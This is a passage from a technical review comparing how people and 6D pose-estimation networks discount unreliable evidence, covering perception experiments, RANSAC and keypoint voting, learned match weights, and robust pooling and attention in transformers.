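| 1.52 dva | Across the ellipse's edge | 2.5 degrees | 4.3 degrees |
| 2.61 dva | Just touching the ellipse | 4.5 degrees | 7.7 degrees |
| 3.7 dva | About 1 dva clear of it | 6.7 degrees | 11.9 degrees |
| 4.79 dva | About 2 dva clear of it | 9.4 degrees | 17.3 degrees |

The experimenters tried many closely spaced values of the disc's weight $\omega$ to find the one that best matched each setting, then averaged these weights within each condition. For example, with the larger disc at 3.7 dva, a setting of 6.4 degrees corresponds to a weight of 0.5, and a setting of 3.3 degrees to a weight of 0.25.

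People's weights followed the robust curve. They were statistically indistinguishable from 1 at the two smaller separations and fell towards 0 at the two larger ones. They were also lower at the highest dot density than at the lowest. The larger disc turned the judged axis more than the smaller disc did, but only because it had more dots, since the dots in both discs had the same weight.

The evidence for full weight is weakest at the smallest separation. For the smaller disc at that separation, the settings predicted by ignoring the disc and by counting it in full are only 2.5 degrees apart. Each observer's settings for mirror-image versions of the displays differed by about 2 to 4 degrees on average. Pooling the two versions should cancel a constant bias, but the predictions are so close that it is still hard to tell a weight of 1 from a weight such as 0.7. The evidence that the weight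 falls at larger separations is stronger, because the predictions there are much farther apart.

Distance from the centre of gaze probably doesn't explain the fall. Even at the largest separation, the centre of the disc is 5.8 degrees of visual angle from the middle of the ellipse, barely farther than the ellipse's tips at 5.45 degrees.

The averages don't show whether observers give the disc partial weight on any one trial. A mean weight of a half could come from an observer who gives the disc half weight every time, or from one who ignores it on half the trials and counts it in full on the rest. These strategies would make an estimator behave very differently on a single image. Cohen and colleagues favour a graded process, but only the spread of individual settings could distinguish the two.

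Five observers with many trials each are enough to show that people can weight dots this way, but too few to show how common it is or how much people differ. The displays had no shading, texture or familiar objects, and the task was to find an axis. A person deciding which way a car faces has other evidence, so the result is useful as a benchmark for networks but is not a general law of human vision.

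### Why residuals are not enough

The effect of density is the main reason Cohen and colleagues reject standard robust estimators as models of what people do. People gave the disc less weight when the dots were denser. In the researchers' simulation, however, tripling the density hardly affected the reweighting method, because adding dots to both clusters in proportion leaves each dot about as far from the axis as before.

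This makes sense if people are judging whether the disc is a separate object. Based on the published areas and densities, the smaller disc held about 1.5, 3 or 4.5 dots on average, compared with about 24, 47 or 71 in the ellipse. One or two dots off to the side could easily be stray dots from the ellipse, but a tight group of five is harder to explain that way.

A toy calculation shows how the number of dots can matter when their distance stays the same. Suppose that before looking at the dots, an observer thinks there is one chance in five that they come from a separate source. Suppose also that each dot's position is twice as likely if they do. With $n$ dots, the odds in favour of a separate source are $2^n/4$, and the weight is the probability that the dots belong to the main cluster after all:

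$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+2^n/4}$$

One dot gets a weight of 0.67, three dots get 0.33 each and five get 0.11 each. Weights based on residuals do not fall this way as dots are added.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a standard robust estimator would not be a model of how people do the task, even if it matched human accuracy. They suggest basing an alternative on a model of how dot clusters arise, perhaps built around a skeleton for each shape, but they don't test a full alternative.

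### Bites and natural hollows

Changing only a feature's apparent origin tests more directly whether people care where the feature comes from. Spröte, Schmidt and Fleming (2016), in *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history*, did this with hollows in flat shapes. For each irregular shape, they made a complete version, a "bitten" version with a piece cut out that left a jagged edge, and a smoothed version in which the same hollow looked like part of the original form. An estimator that uses only a shape's area should give almost the same result for the bitten and smoothed versions.

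In one experiment, 14 observers placed ten dots along the axis of each of 33 such figures. For bitten shapes, their axes approached or crossed the missing region, as if the piece were still there. On average, the fitted axes for bitten shapes were closer to those for complete shapes (a distance of 26.9) than to those for smoothed shapes (41.3). The pattern held for nine of the eleven base shapes.

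That result depended on instructions. Most observers who saw an irregular bitten shape asked whether to mark the axis of the remaining part or of the original object. The experimenters told them to use the original form whenever they saw a bite, but didn't tell them which shapes were bitten. The experiment shows that people can find a bite and compensate for it, but not that they do so by default. In an earlier experiment with symmetrical and mostly familiar shapes, such as an apple, a control group of six compensated without being told to.

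In the final experiment, 12 new observers marked the front and back of four new shapes without the earlier instruction. The places they marked along the outline had a correlation of 0.89 between bitten and complete versions, but only 0.39 between bitten and smoothed versions, although those images were far more alike pixel by pixel. When the same people marked each shape's centre, their answers for bitten shapes were not significantly closer to those for complete shapes than to those for smoothed ones. Many observers seemed reluctant to put a dot in empty space. The front-and-back results suggest that people discount damage without prompting when they decide which end is the front, but this needs a larger test because the experiment used only four shapes.

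These experiments add to the dot experiment by showing that people can treat two hollows of nearly the same shape differently because of their apparent cause. However, they don't yield a weight between 0 and 1, and a bite is missing material rather than extra material like a peg.

### Averaging many separate elements

Other experiments use separate items instead of the parts of one object. In *Robust averaging during perceptual judgment*, De Gardelle and Summerfield (2011) asked people to judge the average colour or shape of several elements. They gave extreme elements less weight, a pattern known as robust averaging.

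Li, Herce Castañón and colleagues (2017), in *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations*, extended this to orientation. On each of 2,048 trials, an observer saw a ring of eight striped patches (gratings) around a central one and judged whether the ring's average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of the central patch. All the patches had high contrast, so none was noticeably less reliable than the others. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers excluded three whose accuracy was below 60%. Patches with a tilt far from that of the central patch had less effect per degree of tilt than patches with a similar tilt to it.

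The model that Li and colleagues fitted raises each patch's tilt $X_i$ from the central patch to a power $k$, then adds up the results:

$$DV=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\operatorname{sign}(X_i)\,|X_i|^k$$

The observer tends to answer clockwise when the total is positive and anticlockwise when it is negative, but noise added after the sum makes the answers somewhat random. With $k=1$ every degree counts equally, but observers' best-fitting values were below 1. Suppose six patches tilt 4 degrees clockwise and two tilt 16 degrees anticlockwise. The plain sum is $24-32=-8$, so the correct answer is anticlockwise. With $k=0.5$ the sum is $12-8=4$, so the observer tends to answer clockwise, which is wrong.

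A rule that makes such errors can still help an observer whose later processing is noisy. In simulations, Li and colleagues compared this compressive rule with plain averaging while holding the overall strength of the response fixed. The compressive rule did better when late noise was high, because it devoted more of that strength to small tilts, which were the most common in the experiment. The advantage disappeared when all tilts were equally common. Among the human observers, those with lower $k$ were also more accurate when the central patch changed from trial to trial. When the patch stayed fixed for a whole block, this was true only of people with high estimated noise.

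This is a weaker kind of robustness than the dot clusters showed. In the fitted model, a patch's influence keeps growing with its tilt, only more slowly, so even a sharply tilted patch still counts. The model also measures each patch's tilt relative to the central patch, not the other seven. If all eight patches tilted 30 degrees from it, each would lose weight even though they agreed with one another.

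Van den Berg and Ma challenged the original finding in a 2012 letter, *Robust averaging during perceptual judgment is not optimal*. They disputed the claim that an ideal observer would discount extremes in this task, and suggested that equal steps on the stimulus scales might not look equal to people. De Gardelle and Summerfield replied that a model should ultimately be judged by whether it predicts behaviour, and that theirs did. Their colour results also partly answer the point about scales. Li and colleagues recount that purple received less weight on a scale from red to purple, where it was extreme, but more on a scale from red to blue, where it was in the middle. A fixed distortion in how people see purple would not produce both effects. Li and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Gorea, Belkoura and Solomon that failed to replicate robust averaging in a two-alternative task.

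The most recent large test gives the effect qualified support. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* (Gibbs, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study in which 206 students judged whether eight faces were on average more positive or more negative. The researchers ranked the faces within each display, so a face counted as extreme only relative to the others. The four middle faces had an average weight of 0.44 and the four outer ones 0.20 (these are normalised regression coefficients, not the 0-to-1 weights of the dot experiment). The difference appeared only when the faces varied widely. A robust rule with a threshold would produce this pattern, since small residuals would keep full weight. But the scale had only 50 steps from angry to happy, and in the variable displays the outermost faces would typically have been within a few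 steps of its ends. If very angry faces all look about equally angry, compression at the ends of the scale could produce the same result.

Weights also depend on factors unrelated to reliability or agreement, such as position and order. *The functional role of spatial anisotropies in ensemble perception* reports that people averaging the orientation of 25 striped patches arranged in a square were strongly biased towards the central patch, with a clear bias in 12 of 15 observers. *Peak-at-end rule* reports that when items appeared one after another, early outliers got less weight than typical items, while those near the end got more.

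People also do not discount extreme data in every task. In *Robust visual estimation as source separation*, Juni, Singh and Maloney measured how much each dot influenced people's estimates of the centre of a cluster. When all the dots came from a single distribution, most observers' weights did not differ significantly from the equal weights that produce the mean position, so distance from the other dots did not by itself make a dot count for less.

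## Pose systems with an explicit step for rejecting bad evidence

People seem to decide for themselves when to ignore part of a display, but engineers have often programmed that decision explicitly into 6D pose systems. In a two-stage pipeline, the network matches points in the image to points on the object's 3D model. The solver then usually discards the matches that disagree with most of the others before it computes the final pose.

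### From matches to a pose

The solver's task is the Perspective-n-Point problem (PnP). A camera projects a point $X$ on the object's model to the image position $(u,v)$ according to

$$z\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=K(RX+t)$$

Here $R$ is the object's rotation, $t$ is its position, $z$ is the point's depth, and the matrix $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre. PnP solves for $R$ and $t$ given $K$, the model points and their image positions.

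Each match gives two equations and the pose has six unknowns, so three matches are the minimum. Three matches can fit up to four different poses, and a fourth match usually settles which one is right. With more matches, no pose fits them all exactly, because the network's predicted positions are slightly off. Solvers therefore look for the pose with the smallest sum of squared reprojection errors, which are the distances in pixels between each point's predicted position and its position under that pose.

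This is least squares, so a single badly placed keypoint can pull the whole pose off, as one bad reading does to a mean.

### RANSAC

Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published RANSAC in 1981. Meer calls their article the first on robust estimation in computer vision, and compares the method to one that Roger Boscovich published in 1755. Boscovich wanted to estimate the ellipticity of the Earth, a problem with two unknowns, and had measurements from five places. He solved the problem with each of the ten possible pairs of measurements, dropped two solutions that were far from the rest, and averaged the other eight.

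Fischler and Bolles also worked from the smallest sets that determine an answer, but 100 matches contain almost four million sets of four, so RANSAC draws sets at random. For a pose, it works like this:

1. Draw four matches at random and compute a pose from them.
2. Use that pose to project the model points of all the matches into the image.
3. Count the matches whose reprojection error is below a threshold, such as 3 pixels. These are the inliers.
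4. Repeat many times and keep the pose with the most inliers.
5. Compute the pose again by least squares, using only its inliers.

In RANSAC's last step, every match has a weight of 0 or 1. A distant match has no influence, as with a redescending M-estimator, but RANSAC doesn't need a good starting estimate.

The number of repetitions depends on the share of good matches, $g$. A sample of $s$ matches contains only good ones with probability $g^s$, so all $N$ samples contain at least one bad match with probability $(1-g^s)^N$. To draw at least one clean sample with confidence $p$, you need

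$$N\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-g^s)}$$

If half the matches are good and each sample contains four matches, $g^s$ is 1/16. For 99% confidence, $N$ must be at least $\log 0.01/\log(15/16)=71.4$, so RANSAC needs 72 samples. The number rises quickly as the share of good matches falls.

| Share of good matches | Samples of four for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 40% | 178 |
| 30% | 567 |
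| 20% | 2,876 |
| 10% | 46,050 |

Small samples keep the number down. With six matches per sample instead of four, half good matches would require 293 samples.

A network can also learn which matches RANSAC should sample first. If that raises the share of good matches in the samples from 30% to 50%, RANSAC needs 72 samples instead of 567. The gain in accuracy may be small, though. Meer reads Brachmann and Rother's 2019 tests of this idea as showing improvements of a few percent at most.

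The formula concerns only the chance of drawing a clean sample. The pose from that sample may still be inaccurate, since four good matches that lie close together can give a poor pose when each is a pixel off. It also may not have the most inliers. Meer notes that RANSAC can fail when someone resizes the images without adjusting the threshold. At twice the size, a good match that was 2 pixels off is 4 pixels off, and a 3-pixel threshold rejects it.

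### Voting for keypoints in PVNet

PVNet, which Sida Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, rejects bad evidence before the solver receives any matches. As Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *6DAttack*, describe it, the network finds the visible part of the object, and every pixel there predicts an arrow towards each keypoint. For pixel $p$ and a keypoint at $c$, the correct arrow is the unit vector

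$$v(p)=\frac{c-p}{\lVert c-p\rVert}$$

A hidden keypoint can therefore still get votes from the visible pixels. To turn the arrows into a position, RANSAC picks two pixels at random, extends their arrows until they cross, and treats the crossing point as a candidate. Every pixel whose arrow points at the candidate to within about 8 degrees votes for it. Repeating this many times gives a set of candidates $h_i$, each with $s_i$ votes.

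PVNet doesn't simply keep the candidate with the most votes. It computes the weighted mean of the candidates and their spread:

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i s_ih_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{\sum_i s_i(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The solver then looks for the pose that minimises

$$\sum_k(x_k-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(x_k-\mu_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the place where the pose would put keypoint $k$. If the candidates for one keypoint have a standard deviation of 1 pixel in every direction and those for another have 4, a squared error at the second keypoint counts one sixteenth as much. This is inverse-variance weighting, with the variance estimated afresh for each image.

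The candidates also spread more in one direction than in others. Suppose two pixels are 20 pixels apart, and each has an arrow pointing at a keypoint 100 pixels away. If one arrow is wrong by 1 degree, the crossing point can move almost 10 pixels farther away but only 1 pixel sideways. With many such pairs, the candidates form a long, thin cloud, and the solver gives much more weight to the keypoint's position across the cloud than along it.

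Voting discards stray pixels, and a keypoint whose location is uncertain gets less weight because its spread is large. But the spread only measures how well the pixels agree. If they all point to the same wrong place, the spread is small and the wrong keypoint gets a high weight.

### Learning the weights

RANSAC is one reason why the network in a two-stage pipeline usually can't learn from the final pose error. A small change in a match usually leaves the same candidate pose in first place, and then a slightly larger change suddenly puts another one there. Neither case tells the training algorithm how to improve the choice. DSAC (short for differentiable RANSAC), which Eric Brachmann and colleagues introduced in 2017 to locate a camera in a known scene, replaces the choice with a probability. Candidate $j$ with score $a_j$ wins with probability

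$$P(j)=\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

and training minimises the expected error $\sum_jP(j)\,\ell_j$, where $\ell_j$ is the pose error of candidate $j$. Say one candidate is 5 degrees off with a score of 2 and another is 30 degrees off with a score of 1. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the expected error is 11.7 degrees. Raising the better candidate's score to 4 reduces it to 6.2. Training can also reduce it by improving the matches from which the candidates came.

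EPro-PnP, a 2022 method by Hansheng Chen and colleagues, gives each match its own weight. The network outputs model points, image positions and weights $w_i$, and the solver produces a probability distribution over poses:

$$p(R,t)\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert w_i\,(\pi(RX_i+t)-x_i)\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ projects a point into the image. The actual method uses separate weights for the horizontal and vertical directions. Training maximizes the probability of the true pose. Setting all the weights to zero would fail, because every pose would then be equally probable and the true one would have very little probability.

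A simplified case shows what this training rewards. Take one match and one direction, and let the match miss by $e$ pixels. The distribution is then a normal curve with standard deviation $1/w$, and the loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\tfrac12w^2e^2-\log w$$

Averaged over many training images, this is lowest when $w^2$ is one divided by the mean squared error. Matches that typically miss by 4 pixels get a $w^2$ of 1/16, and those that typically miss by 1 pixel get a $w^2$ of 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards the textbook rule for weighting noisy cues, and the network estimates each match's reliability from its appearance.

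Such a weight is a prediction of error, learned from the training images. If an unfamiliar image contains a shiny edge that resembles one the network located to within 1 pixel during training, the network may give it a $w^2$ of 1. If the real error is 20 pixels, the correct value is 1/400. The loss can't correct this mistake, because it compares weights with errors only during training. In its basic form, the sum above also doesn't lower a match's weight when that match disagrees with the others.

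In 2018, René Ranftl and Vladlen Koltun built a learned version of iteratively reweighted least squares for a related problem, finding the geometry that links two photographs of the same scene. After each weighted fit, a network takes the matches and their residuals and computes the weights for the next fit, replacing a fixed rule such as Huber's or the biweight. Because the network receives the whole set of matches, it could in principle learn to treat a tight group of outliers differently from scattered ones. Cohen and colleagues found that people make this distinction, but weights based on residuals alone miss it. The network would learn it only if the training data included tight groups of wrong matches.

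### Designs without a list of matches

A direct regressor has no step that tests matches and rejects bad ones. Some designs fall in between, predicting a surface coordinate for every pixel but then passing these coordinates to a second network instead of PnP and RANSAC. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes GDR-Net this way. GDR-Net's successor, *GDRNPP* (2021), led the BOP Challenge, the main public competition in 6D pose, for two consecutive years and was the first to beat methods based on traditional techniques in both accuracy and speed. A system can evidently do very well on benchmark images without a handwritten rejection rule. The scores don't show whether its second network gives bad matches low weights or its first network produces few of them.

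Render-and-compare systems work with whole pictures. They draw the 3D model in a guessed pose, compare the drawing with the photograph and adjust the guess. FoundationPose (2024) starts from a set of guesses, adjusts them repeatedly and uses a network to score the results. *WAPR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan but trains its network to correct much larger errors, of up to 90 degrees. Its fast version starts from 12 poses that combine four viewing directions with three rotations in the image plane. For each pose, the network receives two colour-and-depth images, one real and one rendered, each with a mask marking the object's pixels. It outputs changes in rotation and position. After two rounds, the system keeps the four best-scoring poses and refines them three more times. FoundationPose's scoring network then selects the final pose.

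As in redescending estimation, a refiner can settle on a wrong pose if it starts too far from the right one. On crowded scenes of identical objects, WAPR's average precision, a score that penalises false detections as well as misses, rose from 56.9 with four starting poses to 70.1 with 12, but only to 72.1 with 60. With the same 12 starts on two other sets of images, WAPR recovered 82.4% of poses on average, FoundationPose 74.1%, and a classical method that repeatedly aligns each point with its nearest neighbour 28.2%. Having only 12 starts put FoundationPose at a disadvantage, because it corrects at most 22.5 degrees. FoundationPose's competition entry, which used a different object detector, averaged about 82% on the same two sets, so WAPR's advantage there is probably that it needs fewer starts.

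Such a system can reject bad evidence at two steps. The mask can exclude pixels that belong to other objects, and the scoring network can reject a whole pose. The refining network, which runs between them, has no explicit rule for what to ignore and has to learn it. For example, a peg that isn't in the 3D model will appear in the photograph but not in the rendering. The network could use that difference to discount the peg, but it isn't guaranteed to.

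WAPR's mask experiment suggests that a network can learn to rely too much on an input that was always accurate in training. A version trained with a segmentation model's imperfect masks had a mean precision of 81.8, and a version without masks had 80.7. A version trained with perfect masks had only 76.8 when it was given imperfect ones, which was worse than using no masks at all. The experiment measured accuracy and not the weight the network gave to the mask, but the result is hard to explain without some overreliance on the mask.

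Its training loss also reduces the influence of some data, but it does this for whole training examples rather than image parts. For a rotation error about a single axis, an example has a relative weight of 3.2 at 22.5 degrees, 1 at 45 and 0.09 at 90. This is meant to stop hopeless pairs, in which the two pictures share almost no visible surface, from dominating training.

### What leads the BOP Challenge

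In the BOP benchmark's task for unseen objects, a system receives an object's 3D model and has at most five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare for it (BOP, 2025). FreeZeV2 won the 2024 award for best overall method. It aligns 3D points with RANSAC, which gives it an explicit step for rejecting bad evidence (Caraffa, Boscaini and Poiesi, 2025).

Among entries submitted by the time the 2025 challenge closed on 1 October, FRTPose-WAPR.v2 has the highest accuracy on BOP's leaderboard for locating unseen objects. Its average recall is 0.844, against 0.833 for an updated FreeZeV2. Average recall is the share of objects placed within an error threshold, averaged over several thresholds and measures. FRTPose-WAPR.v2 also leads the separate ranking in which the system isn't told which objects are present, with 0.856 against 0.833. According to BOP's *Submission* (2025), the entry combines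 the two approaches. A small network, trained for about four and a half minutes on each new object, predicts surface coordinates. PnP turns them into a pose, WAPR corrects it, and FoundationPose makes the final small adjustments. A March 2026 entry that uses WAPR without the small network reached 0.845.

The order of the entries is weak evidence about which kind of rejection works best, because these margins are small and the leading 2025 entry takes more than 200 seconds per image, about ten times as long as the updated FreeZeV2. The 2026 edition switched to a different task, which its host workshop, R6D (2026), describes as finding objects in 3D from phrases such as "the tool for watering plants". For objects seen in training, a system called Flose led BOP's leaderboard in August 2026 with a score of 0.865, and the best GDRNPP entry scored 0.837.

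### One hundred matches

Suppose a network produces 100 matches, of which 40 are good and 60 are wrong in unrelated ways. The formula gives 178 samples. (It assumes an unlimited supply of matches. Drawing four different ones from 100 makes clean samples slightly rarer, so the exact number is 196.) A clean sample gives a pose close to the true one, with about 40 inliers. A sample with a bad match gives a false pose that fits the four matches that produced it and very few others. If the wrong matches scatter evenly over an area of 200 by 200 pixels, each has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying within 3 pixels of where a given false pose would put it. A false pose therefore has roughly 5 inliers, and the method picks the true pose even though most of the matches are bad.

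This doesn't contradict the limit of one half on bad data, which applies to the worst case, when all the bad data support the same wrong answer.

If 40 matches are good, 45 agree on one false pose and 15 scatter, RANSAC returns the false pose whenever it samples both, because the false pose has 45 inliers and the true one has 40. With 178 samples, the chance of drawing at least one set of four from the 45 is 99.94%, and more samples raise it further. The final least-squares step then discards the 40 good matches as outliers, and the reprojection error of the remaining 45 is very low even though the pose is wrong.

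RANSAC therefore relies on bad matches not agreeing with one another. That is reasonable when the errors are unrelated, but here a single network produces all the matches from the same crop, often with the same mask. In a bin of identical parts, a mask that extends onto the neighbouring part can yield dozens of correct matches for the wrong object. If a car's front and rear look alike, the network may infer its direction from one weak cue and then assign every pixel the corresponding coordinate at the opposite end. The matches then agree almost perfectly on a pose that is 180 degrees off.

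A small shared shift has the same effect. For an object about 10 centimetres across and 1 metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, moving all the matches 10 pixels to the right is nearly equivalent to moving the object 1.7 centimetres to the right. The shifted position fits the matches to within about half a pixel, so a 3-pixel threshold rejects none of them. Yet the position error is 1.7 centimetres, and ADD accuracy allows only 10% of the diameter, or about 1 centimetre. PVNet's uncertainty would also stay low, since its pixels' votes would cluster tightly around the shifted keypoints. Guo and colleagues exploit this weakness by training a network to move its keypoints by a fixed offset when a chosen object is in view. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly invisible changes to an image can defeat two-stage systems despite RANSAC.

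Comparing the photograph with a rendering of the returned pose could reveal the 10-pixel shift, because the outlines would no longer line up. It would help less with the reversed car, which looks almost the same from behind.

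## Pooling and attention as weighted averages

A direct regressor produces no list of matches to test, but it still has to reduce the evidence from many patches to one answer. It can use pooling, which combines each feature across all the patches, or attention, which forms a weighted average.

### One corrupted patch in ten

Suppose a network describes each of ten patches by an arrow, stored as a horizontal and a vertical feature, and reads the object's direction from the combined arrow. Nine patches give (1, 0), which points to 0 degrees. The tenth is corrupted, and its arrow points straight up.

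Average pooling takes the mean of each feature. If the corrupted arrow has length 3, the result is (0.9, 0.3), which points to 18.4 degrees. Max pooling takes the largest value of each feature, which gives (1, 3) and a direction of 71.6 degrees.

| Length of the corrupted arrow | Turn with average pooling | Turn with max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 degrees | 45 degrees |
| 3 | 18.4 degrees | 71.6 degrees |
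| 9 | 45 degrees | 83.7 degrees |

Max pooling does worse because one large value is enough to set a feature, whatever the other nine patches contain. But it reacts only to values that are too high. If the corrupted arrow points straight down, max pooling ignores the patch, while the average turns by 18.4 degrees the other way. If something plain covers the patch, so that it gives (0, 0), neither direction changes, so missing evidence does no harm in this example.

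Average pooling is a mean, so it can be made robust to outliers in the usual ways. *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) defines pooling as a minimisation inside the network and replaces the squared penalty with Huber's or Welsch's, among others. Welsch's penalty is redescending and gives a value with residual $r$ the weight $\exp(-r^2/2\alpha^2)$. With both thresholds set to 1, Huber pooling reduces the 18.4 degrees to 7.0, and Welsch pooling reduces it to 0.2. Unlike the squared penalty, these penalties have no formula for the minimum, so it must be calculated iteratively.

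*Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021) tested robust pooling in PointNet, a network that classifies clouds of 3D points, after adding outliers to the data. Pooling with Welsch's penalty, or with a squared penalty that becomes constant beyond a threshold, made PointNet significantly more robust, whether or not it had seen outliers in training. The test covered object classification but not orientation.

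### Two ways to gain influence

In attention, each token has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, two lists of numbers that the network computes from the token. The token that is collecting information has a query $q$. Its output is

$$z=\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The score $s_j$ is high when the key matches the query, and the softmax, the formula for $a_j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

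If all ten patches have the same score, attention is average pooling. The next table changes only the corrupted patch's score.

| Score compared with the other nine | Attention weight | Turn with an arrow of length 1 | Turn with an arrow of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lower | 0.006 | 0.3 degrees | 1.0 degrees |
| Equal | 0.10 | 6.3 degrees | 18.4 degrees |
| 1 higher | 0.23 | 16.8 degrees | 42.2 degrees |
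| 3 higher | 0.69 | 65.9 degrees | 81.5 degrees |

A patch can therefore gain influence through a larger weight or a larger value. Both affect the direction of the result in the same way, because each patch contributes in proportion to $e^{s_j}v_j$. For example, raising a patch's score by 3 turns the result as much as making its value vector $e^3 \approx 20.1$ times longer.

They have different limits. A larger weight can at most bring the output to the corrupted patch's own value, because a weighted average can't leave the range of the values it averages. A larger value has no such ceiling in the formula. In practice transformers rescale each token to a standard size before computing its value, so the value can't grow indefinitely, but it can still be several times the usual length. (Some adversarial patches work mainly by capturing attention.)

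### Least squares with weights from elsewhere

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, point out that the output of attention solves a weighted least-squares problem:

$$z=\arg\min_z\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_ja_j(v_j-z)=0$, and since the weights sum to 1, $z=\sum_ja_jv_j$. Because the penalty is quadratic, attention is sensitive to outliers, as the mean is, but it weights the values unequally.

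The weights don't correct for it because they come from the match between query and key. The ratio of two tokens' weights is $e^{s_i-s_j}$, which depends only on the query and those two keys. The ratio is the same whether the other eight patches agree with patch $i$ or contradict it. It doesn't depend on the values either, so a patch can have an ordinary key and an extreme value.

Attention can still weight patches differently. A network could learn to give blurred patches keys that get low attention scores, which would be a form of inverse-variance weighting. It could also learn queries that match only patches with the object's texture, which would leave out a scrap of another material. A patch's own appearance can show that it is noisy or that it isn't part of the object, but not that it disagrees with the other patches. Detecting disagreement requires comparing the patches' values, which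 one attention layer working on raw patches never does.

### The same operation as a robust estimator

A derivation from 2026 seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, treats every token as a noisy reading of one shared direction. The query is the current estimate of that direction, and the keys are readings to test against it. If the query and key both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c_j$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c_j)$. Welsch's weight is then

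$$\exp\left(-\frac{2(1-c_j)}{2\alpha^2}\right)=e^{-1/\alpha^2}\,e^{c_j/\alpha^2}$$

The factor $e^{-1/\alpha^2}$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, leaving a softmax over the cosines. Softmax attention is therefore one step of iteratively reweighted least squares with a redescending penalty, and a key that points away from the query has almost no influence.

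The result assumes, among other things, that all the keys are equally precise and that the queries and keys have a standard length. Some transformers rescale both, but many don't, and then a long key can get more weight than a better match. For example, if the query is (1, 0), a key equal to it has a dot product of 1 with the query, while a key of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees has a dot product of 1.5 and so gets more weight. Racioppo explains that the ordinary dot product lacks the term that would penalise long keys.

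The two readings are mathematically compatible because they measure different residuals. Hou and colleagues take the weights as given and measure how far each value lies from the output. Racioppo asks where the weights come from and measures how far each key lies from the query. A token's key can therefore be close to the query while its value badly distorts the average. This happens less easily in Racioppo's original estimator, where the same measurement is used to set the weight and compute the average. Transformers use separate learned matrices to compute keys and values, so a token's key may not reveal that its value is an outlier.

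Attention also differs from ordinary robust estimation in that it compares each token with a query, which need not be near the consensus. In a vision transformer every patch has its own query, so a corrupted patch will often match itself and similar patches and reject the sound ones. The biweight also rejects sound points when it starts at an outlier instead of at the median.

### Reweighting by disagreement

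Hou and colleagues' remedy replaces the quadratic penalty and leaves the trained network otherwise unchanged. Their layer runs iteratively reweighted least squares, starting from the ordinary attention output $z$. In each round, it multiplies every attention weight by a factor that depends on the distance $r_j$ from that token's value to $z$, rescales the products to sum to 1, and takes the new weighted average as $z$. The factor is $\min(1,\delta/r_j)$ for Huber's penalty and $\max(1/r_j-1/\gamma,\,0)$ for the redescending minimax concave penalty (MCP). The layer runs three rounds by default.

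When attention is equal and the corrupted arrow has length 3, three rounds with $\delta=1$ reduce the turn from 18.4 to 6.2 degrees. MCP with $\gamma=4$ reduces it to 0.7 degrees in one round and almost to zero in two.

The method fails when the corrupted patch's influence comes from its attention weight. If that patch has an arrow of length 1 and a score 3 higher than the others, it holds 69% of the attention. The ordinary output, at 65.9 degrees, is then already closer to the corrupted value than to the nine sound ones. Reweighting with the same MCP discounts the sound patches, and the answer moves to 80, 87 and 89 degrees over three rounds. The limit of one half on bad data applies here to shares of attention rather than the number of patches, so one patch in ten can exceed it.

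Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from a different description of attention. If the keys have a standard length, the output equals a classical regression estimate that averages the values of nearby keys, with nearness measured by a bell-shaped function called a kernel. The formula is a ratio of two density estimates, one for keys and values together and one for keys alone. An outlying token distorts both densities, so they make the densities robust:

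1. Rescale the keys and compute the kernel between every query and every key.
2. Measure how far each token lies from the estimated density of all tokens. For a Gaussian kernel this distance is large when few other tokens are nearby.
3. Turn the distances into weights with the penalty of Huber or Hampel, once for the keys alone and once for keys and values together. One round is enough in practice.
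4. Put the weights into the two densities and take their ratio.

Unlike ordinary attention, this compares tokens with one another. A second version finds the weights by scaling the density up and projecting it onto the nearest weighted density, which gives more weight to crowded regions and takes more computation. A third draws several random subsets of the tokens, finds the one whose average kernel value is the median, and applies ordinary attention only to that subset.

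A rule that gives crowded regions more weight could make orientation estimates worse. The handle that shows which way a mug is turned may occupy only one or two patches, and their tokens may resemble no others in the image. A plain tabletop fills many similar patches. A density test could therefore discount the handle and keep the tabletop. Neither group of researchers tested pose, so how often this happens has not been measured.

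### Results on images

The image experiments all measure classification accuracy under small changes to the pixels. A budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM makes the change in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and PGD takes several smaller steps. Hou and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to test a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

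| Attention in the model | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.74% | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
| Huber, 3 rounds, $\delta=9$ | 98.75% | 34.98% | 1.86% | 0.18% |
| MCP, 3 rounds, $\gamma=2$ | 98.40% | 56.41% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
| MCP, 8 rounds, $\gamma=4$ | 91.36% | 76.16% | 47.22% | 33.40% |

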